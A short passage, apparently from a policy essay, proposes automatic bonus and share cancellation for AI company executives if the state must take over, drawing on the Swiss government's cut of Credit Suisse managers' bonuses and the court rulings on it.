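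Graduated penalties can start with managers' pay. For example, the Swiss finance ministry cut or cancelled the bonuses of managers in Credit Suisse's top three levels, and finews' *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that the Federal Supreme Court found this lawful in October 2026. According to Bilanz, a lower court had ruled that the government could only suspend the bonuses while its support lasted. That would have left the managers with little lasting loss.

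Cancelling a bonus does not interrupt a bank's payments or an AI developer's service, so officials have less reason to hold back than they do with bondholders or data centres. But the Swiss managers could not have known in advance what they would lose, and the dispute lasted more than three years. A government could instead require AI executives' contracts to cancel unpaid bonuses and shares automatically if the state has to take over. Officials could still waive the term to keep someone they needed, but only one executive at a time.
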